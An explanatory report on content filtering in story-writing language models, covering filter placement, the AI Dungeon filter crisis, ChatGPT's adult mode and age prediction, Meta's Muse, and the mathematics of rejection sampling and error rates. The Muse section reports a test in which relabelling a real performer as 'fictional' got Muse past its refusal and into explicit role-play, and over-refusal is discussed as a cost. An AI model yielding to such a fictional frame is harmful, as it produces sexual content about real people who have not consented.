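# Content filtering in language models that write open-ended stories

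## How story-writing models are made and where content can be blocked

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the opening of a story, it writes what comes next, for as long as someone keeps asking. Content filtering refers to the methods companies use to keep certain material, such as explicit sex or instructions for making a weapon, out of what the model writes. What is forbidden varies by operator (a company or developer that offers a model to the public).

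Story-writing is a kind of open-ended generation, meaning the text has no fixed end and no single right answer. In the text adventure AI Dungeon, for example, a model continues the story from whatever the player types, so the plot can go in any direction.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 573,453 English-language conversations that users of a free ChatGPT-based chatbot had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. About 34% involved a request for fiction. Of those, 49% were fan fiction (stories that borrow another author's characters) and 27% were sexually explicit. However, 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when only one conversation per user is counted, the share of fiction falls to 7.1%. The chatbot also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits. The figures therefore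 show that there are many requests for explicit stories, but not how common such requests are among ordinary users.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge collection of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace this kind of prediction to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on telegraphy and other messages. Early programs estimated the probabilities by counting word sequences. For "Call me Ishmael", a program looked up how often "me" follows "Call" in a body of text. For decades, the standard model used only the previous two words. Neural networks instead learn patterns that also apply to sequences that weren't in their training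 text, and current models can take millions of earlier words into account.

The probability of a whole text is then a product, with one factor per token:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write a story, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Suppose that after "The apprentice reached for the" the model gives 60% to "vial", 30% to "knife" and 10% to "lute". Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 "vial" rises to 78% and "lute" falls to 2%, while at T = 2 they are 47% and 19%. Higher temperatures make the prose more varied and unexpected content of every kind more likely.

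A story generated this way has no fixed end. The model stops when it samples a token that marks the end of a text, or when the software reaches a length limit, but the user can then ask for another chapter that continues from the story so far.

The kinds of text a model can continue depend on the text it was trained on. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive that held around 250 billion web pages when *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) described it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from the archive. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the sample and creative writing (stories, chapters of novels, poems, lyrics) only 1.9%. Pages on adult topics made up 1.1%. The creative writing still came to 3.8 billion tokens, roughly the length of 30,000 novels,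 and commercial training sets contain trillions of tokens.

Language models also learn from books. The first GPT model, in 2018, was trained on a collection of seven thousand novels. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Companies no longer say exactly what they train on. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), public statements and lawsuits make it very likely that the training data still includes books, and its experiments extracted long, near-verbatim passages from commercial models.

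It is mostly unknown whether a given model was trained on fan fiction from the site Archive of Our Own. *Trigger Warnings* (2022) reports a crawl of 7,866,512 works from the site, 571,525 of which carried a label for graphic violence. *FicSim* (2025) says works posted since the site restricted crawlers are relatively unlikely to be in training data. Training on fan fiction may not affect a model's style much, since *FicSim* also cites a comparison that found no statistically significant difference between fan fiction and the novels it imitates.

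Novels seem to teach models to make up plausible people. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model, one trained with novels and one without, and concluded that this ability is fiction's main contribution. BERT fills in blanks and doesn't continue stories, so this is indirect evidence about today's systems, but it fits what they do. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a love scene or a massacre much as it continues a recipe. Developers have not yet trained it to decline anything.

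### One request, four places to block it

Suppose a user asks a model for a story about an apothecary's apprentice who poisons the duke who hanged her brother. An operator can block content at four points between collecting the training data and showing the user the story.

The earliest place to block content is the training data, which developers can filter months before the user typed anything. A training-data filter removes documents from the collection before pretraining. Albalak and colleagues describe the general form as a function that scores each document and a rule that uses the score to make a decision, for instance to keep only documents that score above 0.9. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) write in *Toxicity of the Commons* that in practice developers block listed web addresses, drop pages that contain listed words, or use a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories)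 to do the scoring. Filtering at this stage changes what the model learns. If the filter removed every page with a poisoning, the model would have to write the duke's death from whatever related material was left. The filter also affects every user, since nobody can reverse it for one novelist without further training.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers and then on judgements about which of two replies is better. Part of this process, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline some requests or steer them elsewhere. Written rules guide post-training. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. However, Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always follow the document, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)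 says that no training process can cover every case that comes up in real use.

Refusal training changes what a model tends to do but leaves much of its knowledge in place. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) argues that this holds for books that American libraries have faced pressure to remove. In its account, a model learns the link between a title and its controversial content in pretraining, and later training changes how the model talks about that link without erasing it. This explanation is based on the models' answers, not on an examination of their internals. In the apprentice's case, a post-trained model might well write the murder but leave the poison vague, even though its training data included a good deal about poisons.

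The last two places where content can be blocked are outside the model. A prompt filter is a separate program that checks the user's message before the model receives it, so it has to judge a word like "poisons" before any story exists. An output filter checks the finished passage, so it can judge what the model wrote, but the user has to wait because the software can't show the text until the filter has checked it. Instead of blocking a flagged reply, the system can have a second model rewrite it and the filter check it again, a set-up that Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) also tested in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*.

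Both filters leave the model unchanged and control only what gets through, so they are easy to adjust but also easy to remove. Arnett and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can run it without a filter. For such models, the developer can rely only on choices made in training.

### Why fiction is a hard case

A crime novel can describe a murder in detail without recommending one. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes classifiers that miss this distinction and so block people who quote hateful language to answer it. The distinction is even harder to apply to fiction. When one character insults another, the character uses the insult while the author only attributes it to the character, and the text may well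 show no disapproval.

Arnett and colleagues tried to build the distinction into a scale that gives 0 to text that objectively mentions violence or stereotypes and 3 to text that promotes hatred or calls for violence. The scale is sensible for newspapers, but it isn't obvious how to score a story narrated by the guard, which is neither objective nor a call to action.

The same words may also be fine in one scene and forbidden in another. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces a set of content rules for a game developer. The rules allow fights, threats, blood and corpses, but never severed limbs. Characters may abuse a nation, because the plot involves wars between countries, but not a religion or an ethnic group. The script may mention a sex crime but not show one. A general-purpose filter doesn't take such rules into account, and *Static Vs. Agentic Game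 Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes players whose combat scenes triggered the filters on OpenAI's service.

Users also steer the story. One person in Gupta and colleagues' data returned in more than 30 similar conversations to a story about a news editor, Meredith Lexington, who travels back to 1994, and changed a few details each time. That story is harmless, but the same habit can gradually lead to a plot that no single message asked for. It also means that the evidence a filter needs may appear much earlier in the story. For example, whether a love scene in chapter nine is permissible can depend on a character's age. If the story gave that age only in chapter one, a filter that checks only the newest passage will miss it.

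### Facts, subjects and manner

People who argue about filtering often want to block different things. Some want to block facts, such as how to make a nerve agent. Others object to subjects such as sex or cruelty, and others to slurs and to abusive or contemptuous language. The apprentice's story could contain all three, in the poison recipe, the duke's slow death and the guard's language.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats dangerous facts differently from erotica and extreme gore. It makes almost no allowance for context with dangerous facts, even in fiction. This makes sense, since a working recipe is just as usable when a character recites it. The Spec does allow erotica and extreme gore in some contexts, including artistic ones. Yet in its own example, a user who asks for a steamy story about sex on a train gets a version without explicit detail, so a request for a story evidently doesn't count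 as an artistic context by itself. OpenAI has talked of a more permissive mode for adults. It had no launch date as of September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Sexual content involving minors is the only subject the Spec prohibits under all circumstances, including in fiction.

The rules on tone allow a roast when the user asks for one, but they prohibit hateful content about protected groups except in critical, analytical or educational settings. Fiction is not among those exceptions, so it is unclear whether the rules allow a character like the bigoted guard.

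Confusing rules about subjects with rules about dangerous facts leads to bad filters. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) considers the request "make a sexy novel" and notes that it contains no practical guidance for doing anything in the real world. A rule about dangerous facts should therefore not catch it, though a rule about subjects might reasonably do so.

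### Reliability and quality

A reliable filter for fiction makes few misses (forbidden text that gets through) and few false alarms (permitted text that the filter blocks). The same 2026 work on moderation criteria has examples of both errors. At least one model flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" although the rule allowed it, while hostile passages got through because they contained none of the usual threatening words. When the model itself refuses a request that its own rules permit, researchers call it over-refusal, which has the same effect on the user as a filter's false alarm.

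A filter's miss rate is the share of forbidden passages it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted passages it blocks. If 100 of 1,000 passages are forbidden, and a filter blocks 90 of those and 45 of the 900 permitted ones, its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. But a third of the passages it blocked were permitted. When a filter scores text against a threshold, a stricter threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

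Hu and colleagues prefer to score the whole system. They measure harmful content seen by the user as a share of all turns, rather than of replies shown, because the number of replies shown changes with the amount of blocking. They also count a false positive whenever a harmless prompt ends in a block, whatever the model might have written. This is surely the right approach for a writer in mid-story.

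A story's quality includes its fluency, variety, faithfulness to character and, ultimately, whether readers prefer it to other versions. A model may write smooth sentences but give every heroine the same name. Variety has become a research goal of its own, and *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a model further on 150 books spread evenly across genres. A filter can reduce faithfulness to character in ways a fluency score doesn't measure, for example by making a vengeful apprentice suddenly forgive an enemy.

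Readers' preference is the hardest to determine because it varies from reader to reader. Gupta and colleagues object that researchers usually test models with short, generic prompts and mark them down for predictable plots, whereas the users in their data wrote long, detailed requests and often wanted more of what they already knew. By their argument, a fair test of a story starts from what its reader asked for.

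## Three products that tried to limit what stories contain

Latitude (AI Dungeon), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Meta (its assistant Muse) have each had to decide in public what a story-writing model may write for its users. Players' complaints and journalists' tests of these products show how a filter fails in use, but measuring how often it fails requires an audit on a representative sample.

### AI Dungeon before the filter

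Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. The first version ran on a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use. Utah Business magazine reported that the game had 100,000 players in its first week and, six weeks later, more than a million players and six million stories.

Sexual content turned up within days. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some players complained that the game brought up sex unprompted, for instance when a character mounted a dragon to travel somewhere. Players also noticed in the early months that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they posted warnings online. On the game's Reddit forum, Latitude cofounder Nick Walton acknowledged the unwanted sexual content and said the company was working on a filter, about sixteen months before the filter that caused the revolt.

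Walton later explained the difficulty to Utah Business by comparing AI Dungeon with ordinary games. Developers of an ordinary game start with nothing and program each thing that can happen, whereas with a language model everything is possible from the start and developers have to work out how to limit it.

Latitude first limited content by word, with a "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain terms. Some players found that this improved the game's erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. The filter didn't block these, so erotic content stayed in the stories.

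In 2020 players noticed another experiment, a filter that changed the word "rape" to "respect". Latitude dropped it. WIRED doesn't report why, but the filter had obvious flaws. It left the event in the story under another name, and it would have made nonsense of a courtroom scene in which a survivor accuses her attacker. If the program also matched letters inside longer words, it would have turned "drapes" into "drespects". Programmers call this kind of false match the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

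In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service instead of publishing. Latitude sent OpenAI the text of a story and got the continuation back. One veteran player called the jump in creativity "heavenly" and said the game had also become more inventive with explicit themes. As the supplier, OpenAI could now set conditions. It required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but had made an exception for Latitude.

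### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the crisis began. OpenAI told WIRED that a new monitoring system had detected players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters*, an AI Dungeon help page with a 2023 copyright date, that it became aware of players publishing such stories and that it started the conversation with OpenAI.

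By Latitude's account, OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid this material, and Latitude agreed with the change but had little time to comply. It could either build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked sex and fantasy violence in general and would have ruled out many ordinary adventures. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling the players. Some stories stopped with an error message that the AI didn't know what to say. Players compared experiences and concluded that the filter was stopping sexual stories that involved minors or animals. The next day, Latitude wrote in a blog post that it wanted to prevent sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including in fantasy settings.

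The filter also blocked text that the policy allowed, and the best-known example was a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist applied to both what players typed and what the model wrote. A blocklist can match an age but can't distinguish a child's age from a computer's. It would presumably also miss a child whose age the story never states. Latitude admits that there were so many false alarms that even players who understood the policy had trouble writing permitted stories.

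Players could also lose their accounts because of a false alarm. The first version of the filter banned people automatically, and Latitude says that some of those bans were mistakes. Some players lost their accounts over content they didn't write, according to AI Dungeon's help page. The software sends the story so far back to the model at every turn, so a sentence the model just wrote becomes part of the player's next request. An anonymous commenter under the Techdirt study complained that the system suspended players for continuing from a passage the model had produced, though a single comment is weak evidence.

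The model probably learned to write such things when Latitude fine-tuned it, which means training OpenAI's model further on a smaller collection of text, in this case adventure stories. Players examined the collection and found what Latitude calls "unsafe data". Latitude confirms this, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. It says that it should have screened the stories before using them, and that it removed the unsafe ones and trained a new model. Latitude doesn't describe the material exactly, but the admission comes in its account of how players lost their accounts under the new policy, so the material very probably included sexual content involving minors.

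Latitude adds that OpenAI's base model was also trained on unsafe data, and that this is why the game kept producing the content after the clean-up. This claim is weaker because Latitude doesn't explain how it checked another company's training data, and it had a motive to share the blame. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on billions of words from the web. If Latitude is right, it was banning some players for passages that its own training and OpenAI's had made more likely.

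### Private stories and human readers

The false alarms annoyed players, but they were most upset that Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged. Latitude says it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. The filter's many false alarms made this worse, because somebody had to read a flagged story before it was fair to ban the player.

A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that the community felt betrayed. Mimi and others accepted that Latitude should police public stories, but they objected to the company reading fiction that players had meant to keep private, much of it sexual but only about adults. Mimi had used the game to explore parts of their own mind, which is hard to do when a stranger may be reading.

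Others worried that the rules would expand. One user wrote on the game's Discord server (a group chat) that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to put much work into the product when Latitude could keep widening its enforcement.

Players also had reason to doubt that Latitude could keep their stories safe. One player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words that suggested explicit sex. This figure comes from counting words, so it has the same weakness as Latitude's filter, but it is close to the 27% that Gupta and colleagues found among fiction requests to a chatbot. It suggests that many players had stories they wouldn't want a moderator to read.

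The companies also had arguments for filtering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions were difficult but that this one wasn't. OpenAI could also argue that an AI Dungeon story differs from a private diary because the company's own model writes much of the text. A firm that refuses to produce a certain kind of scene is limiting its own actions as well as its customers'. Some of the fiction was also public, because players could share their work through a feature called Explore. Latitude said the first stories to cause concern were published ones.

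Latitude's position was more awkward because it depended on one supplier. In February 2021, Walton had told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid content they didn't want than restrict what they wrote. Two months later, it had to choose between that principle and access to GPT-3. It promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

Both sides thus agreed on most of the rule but disagreed about how to enforce it. Latitude came to agree with players that human review of their unpublished stories invaded their privacy, and it ended the practice in August 2021. The companies prevailed on the content itself, since few players defended that content and Latitude still forbids it.

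Meanwhile, the game had lost much of its players' goodwill. Its rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, and the volunteers who ran its unofficial Discord server had to shut down the discussion so they could sleep.

### Sending flagged requests elsewhere

By early May 2021, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's broader filtering technology, which Latitude had tried to avoid. In mid-August, Latitude announced a compromise. When a request set off OpenAI's filter, the game would now pass it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, and the story would continue under Latitude's rules.

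This made the filter's mistakes less disruptive to players, though OpenAI's filter was no more accurate than before. If a knight's sword fight set off the filter, the player got the next passage from a different model and perhaps waited longer for it, since Latitude warned that its own models would be slower. OpenAI's models no longer had to write scenes that the company objected to. In these cases, Latitude became responsible for catching sexual content about minors, which both companies wanted to prevent.

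Latitude has since changed its main supplier and no longer depends on a single one. The rules on AI Dungeon's help page still prohibit the sexual exploitation of children. The company encrypts stories, and no person moderates a story unless the player publishes it. Latitude says that players now rarely have problems with the filters, but it gives no figures and is not the best judge of its own filters. Its stated approach does include the two changes that players had demanded most, fewer false alarms and no human readers.

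By then, some players had left for NovelAI, a rival that appeared within weeks of the April filter and promised to treat users better than AI Dungeon had. A reporter for Utah Business watched its Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product had reached an early test version. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an openly published model outside OpenAI's control. OpenAI could threaten to cut off Latitude, but nobody could withdraw a model that NovelAI had already downloaded, so NovelAI could set its own limits within the law.

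### ChatGPT's adult mode

Latitude tried to restrain a model that would write anything. OpenAI later had the opposite problem with ChatGPT, whose refusal training made it turn down explicit stories that many adults wanted.

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Wilkins recounts in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that OpenAI had relaxed its Model Spec eight months earlier. Until then, the spec had prohibited all sexual content. A user complained on OpenAI's forum that the model still refused content the policy now allowed, accused the company of "sterilizing art" and asked for a mode for adults who had verified their age. The user also asked what ChatGPT counted as erotica, which was a fair question because the word gives a novelist little idea of which scenes the model will write.

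Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was not the world's "elected moral police". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff and came only hours after the company had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing.

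OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. When the company briefed its wellbeing council in January, the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI-written erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also warned that people might use the mode compulsively and move towards increasingly extreme material.

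In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without setting a new date. It said that it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The news agency AFP also reported, in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), that some employees doubted whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors thought that it put the company's reputation at risk for little gain.

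Of these reasons, the technical one matters most for fiction. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers found it unexpectedly hard to get reliable erotica out of models that OpenAI had trained to avoid sex. When they trained the models on datasets that included sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse.

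Latitude had run into much the same difficulty five years earlier with a far weaker model. A rule against all sexual content is fairly easy to apply because the filter only has to recognise the subject. If the rule allows sex between consenting adults but no other sexual content, the filter must also determine the characters' ages and whether they consent, which a story may imply without stating. An adult mode would therefore have needed a better filter than the ordinary ChatGPT, even though it permitted more. These accounts rest on unnamed insiders and don't give failure rates, but they show that the difficulty persisted through several generations of models.

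### A different rule for each reader

Adult mode was meant to apply different rules to adults and children. A single rule for everybody is either too strict for adults or too loose for children. An operator can avoid this choice by having two rules, as cinemas do, provided it knows which readers are adults.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published on 20 January 2026, describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, among other things. It applies the same limits when the estimate is uncertain. Adults who have been misjudged can take a selfie to confirm their age through a company called Persona.

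OpenAI's system can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had some 100 million underage users a week and at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given millions of teenagers access to erotica. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second combines both kinds of mistake.

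A content filter can't correct the mistake of classing a minor's account as adult. If a 15-year-old with such an account asks for an explicit love story about two adults, the filter applies the adult rule, as OpenAI designed it to, and lets the story through.

The opposite mistake is to classify an adult as a minor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode, and that some saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy. For a writer, this is worse than having a single passage wrongly blocked, which can be fixed by rephrasing, because the stricter rules apply to everything the writer produces until they prove their age. The limits on romantic and violent role-play alone cover a large part of what people do in games like AI Dungeon.

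OpenAI uses the stricter rule whenever it is unsure whether a user is an adult. This protects more minors but inconveniences more adults, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the looser rule allows erotica.

OpenAI has tried to make proof of age less intrusive. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page that it revised in autumn 2026, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI learns only the user's date of birth or an estimate of age. Once Persona has verified an adult, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. On the same page, OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" and says that predictions can change. An account may therefore move from the adult version to the teenage one after months of use, and a novelist could face stricter rules halfway through a book.

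The same page lists the general topics a user talks about as one of the possible signals, so the system might estimate a lower age for an adult who writes stories about a boarding school than for one who writes about divorce.

So far OpenAI has used age prediction only to make the rules stricter. On 18 August 2026 it began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with more limits. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. In September, erotica was still restricted for everyone, according to A Crítica. Adults therefore risk being mistaken for teenagers but have not received the freedom that age prediction was supposed to give them.

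Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's stricter version in October, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. If that verdict is right, applying the correct rule to a teenager doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Muse

Meta applied its age limit to a whole product when it launched Muse, a personal assistant for people aged 18 and over, on 8 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse mostly handles tasks such as email and calendars, but in October a WIRED journalist reported that it would also take part in explicit sexual conversation on request.

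Meta replied that this was intended. According to its statement, which PCWPlus' *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni* reproduces in Hungarian, Muse is for adults and therefore permits adult conversations, which run on private, secure virtual machines that only the user can access. Meta says Muse is meant to help people get things done and doesn't block legal adult behaviour. This is close to Altman's argument of a year earlier, except that Meta had already released the product. OpenAI doesn't allow such conversations in Dots, its rival to Muse, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, tries to steer them towards calmer subjects.

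Two American advocates objected. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called Meta's attitude careless and said the company had always put dependence and heavy use ahead of safety. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center was more worried about what happens to the text afterwards. She didn't dispute that Meta's machines were secure, but said that somebody who broke into a user's account could use the chats there for blackmail. AI Dungeon's players had feared moderators and an insecure database, but Schroeder's concern applies even if no employee reads the chats.

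Creators who sell sexual content on the subscription site OnlyFans had a different complaint. They asked why Meta restricted their accounts on its social networks while letting its own assistant talk about sex. According to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*, Meta answered that a private conversation between an adult and an AI differs from promoting services on a social network. AI Dungeon's players had wanted the same distinction in 2021, with looser rules for private text than for public posts. The creators could reasonably reply that the distinction also suits Meta's business. Even in private conversations, Muse's terms prohibit intimate images of people who haven't consented, child sexual abuse material and the sexual exploitation of minors.

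*'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), which 404 Media published in November, describes a test that shows how a fictional frame can get around a refusal. Vanniall, an adult performer, posed as one of her own fans and asked Muse to play her at a convention so that the fan could practise meeting her. Muse agreed. When she asked it to make the character someone who never says no, Muse refused because the request involved a real person. She then suggested that it look up her professional work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again, explaining that her work doesn't establish what she would agree to in private.

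Those were good answers, but Muse was willing to play a "fictional" version of Vanniall who was otherwise identical to her, and the role-play became explicit. Vanniall had wanted to know whether Muse would stop a fan who ignored her boundaries, as a real fan had recently done at a convention, and she found that it encouraged such a fan instead.

Muse had objected that a real woman hadn't consented. Calling the character fictional didn't resolve that objection, because the character still had her name, job and public history. Novelists do put real people into invented scenes, so a rule against every such character would block a good deal of legitimate fiction. It is also unclear whether Muse broke Meta's rules. The terms that 林 lists prohibit nonconsensual intimate images and privacy violations, but they don't clearly mention written role-play about a real adult.

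## What proofs and simple probability say about filtering stories

Even a filter that made no mistakes, unlike AI Dungeon's, would change what a model writes. A short calculation shows by how much, and another shows how quickly small error rates add up over a long story. Since 2024, computer scientists have studied whether a program can learn from examples to write only permitted text, and have proved some limits on what any method can guarantee.

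### A perfect filter

Suppose a model writes a story passage by passage, and a filter that never makes mistakes checks each one. If a passage is forbidden, the software discards it and the model writes another from the same point, until one is allowed. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Let e be the probability that a new passage is forbidden, given the story so far.

The model always writes at least one draft. With probability e that draft is forbidden and the process starts over, so the expected number of drafts, N, satisfies N = 1 + eN. Solving for N gives

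N = 1/(1 − e)

The filter also changes how likely each passage is. If the unfiltered model writes passage x with probability p(x), the filtered system never writes x when it is forbidden, and otherwise writes it with probability

q(x) = p(x)/(1 − e)

Every allowed passage becomes more likely by the same factor. If the duke was twice as likely to die offstage as to survive, and both versions are allowed, he still is. Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions by averaging log(q/p) over the passages that the new system writes, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here q/p is 1/(1 − e) for every passage, so the average is simply

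shift = −log(1 − e)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means nothing has changed. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give both formulas for a rule that applies to single tokens, and the algebra is the same for passages. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) adds that, by this measure, no method that always obeys the rule can cause a smaller shift than a perfect filter with redrawing.

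| Share of passages forbidden (e) | Expected drafts | Shift in nats | Chance that the first five drafts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.01 | almost zero |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 3% |
| 95% | 20 | 3.0 | 77% |

A user would hardly notice a filter that rejects 1% of drafts. At a 95% rejection rate, the model writes an average of 20 drafts for each passage it shows, and an operator who gave up after 20 would still have nothing to show 36% of the time. Strict rules can produce rejection rates this high. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that when drafts had to follow a formal grammar, fewer than 1% passed, so each success took more than 100 drafts on average.

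In fiction, e depends mostly on the story so far. If two lovers have closed the bedroom door after nine chapters of longing, a good model will very probably write the scene those chapters have led up to. Such scenes aren't rare for an operator that forbids explicit sex, because many users ask for explicit stories.

The average e over all scenes is not enough to tell how many drafts a filter will need. Suppose one scene in 100 has an e of 95% and the others have an e of 0.05%. The overall share of forbidden passages is still 1%, but the average number of drafts is 1.19, compared with 1.01 if every scene had an e of 1%. Nearly all of the extra drafts come from the one scene with the high e. A perfect filter therefore needs few extra drafts except where the story so far makes forbidden text likely.

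A shift in nats also doesn't measure quality. If the rules forbid 95% of continuations, the filter picks from the remaining 5%, and the formula gives 3.0 nats whether those are good or bad. They might include a tactful cut to the next morning, which many readers would like as much as a forbidden scene, or a messenger who bursts in for no reason.

Checking each passage also produces a different mix of stories from checking only whole stories. Suppose the apprentice is equally likely to confront the duke or to flee the city. The filter allows both passages, but it forbids 95% of the next passages after a confrontation and only 1% after a flight. A filter that checks each passage leaves the confrontation at 50%, but then needs 20 drafts on average to get an allowed next passage. A filter that checks only whole stories, and restarts each forbidden one from the beginning, rejects most stories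 with a confrontation, so their share of the finished stories falls to about 5%.

The whole-story filter changes less by the measure above (0.65 nats, against 1.50 for the passage filter). But a writer who wanted the confrontation would surely prefer the passage filter, because it at least lets the confrontation happen.

Lipkin and colleagues want the whole-text distribution, and they think checking step by step leads to dead ends. In their example, a model may not use words of more than five letters and has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". It has broken no rule yet, but it has no good way to continue. They therefore run several drafts side by side and drop the ones with few permitted continuations left. That works well for database queries, where any correct query will do. In a story, it would tend to drop the dangerous plots early, before anything forbidden had happened.

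### Filters that make mistakes

Real filters miss some forbidden passages and block some permitted ones. Suppose that 1% of passages are forbidden and the filter misses one in ten of them. Each passage then has a 0.1% chance of being forbidden text that reaches the user. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one miss in 500 passages is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 = 39%

False alarms add up in the same way. If the filter blocks 0.5% of permitted passages, a writer whose story has 200 permitted passages has a 63% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.995^200). These rates are only illustrations, and audits are needed to find the real ones. To keep the chance of a miss below 1% over 500 passages, the operator would need a miss rate of no more than about one in 50,000 passages. An open-ended story has no set length, so any fixed miss rate above zero makes a miss almost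 certain if the user continues for long enough.

When forbidden text is rare, even a fairly accurate filter can flag more permitted passages than forbidden ones. If 1% of 10,000 passages are forbidden, a filter that catches 95% of those and flags 2% of the rest will flag 95 forbidden passages and 198 permitted ones. About a third of its flags are right. If Latitude's staff had reviewed flags from a filter like this, they would have read about two permitted private passages for every forbidden one.

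The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it silently redraws, a 2% false-alarm rate means the operator generates about 2% more drafts, and the writer sees no error message, so the loss is harder to notice. A filter that wrongly flags permitted stabbings as forbidden gore would gradually remove stabbings from crime novels, and writers wouldn't know that better drafts had been discarded.

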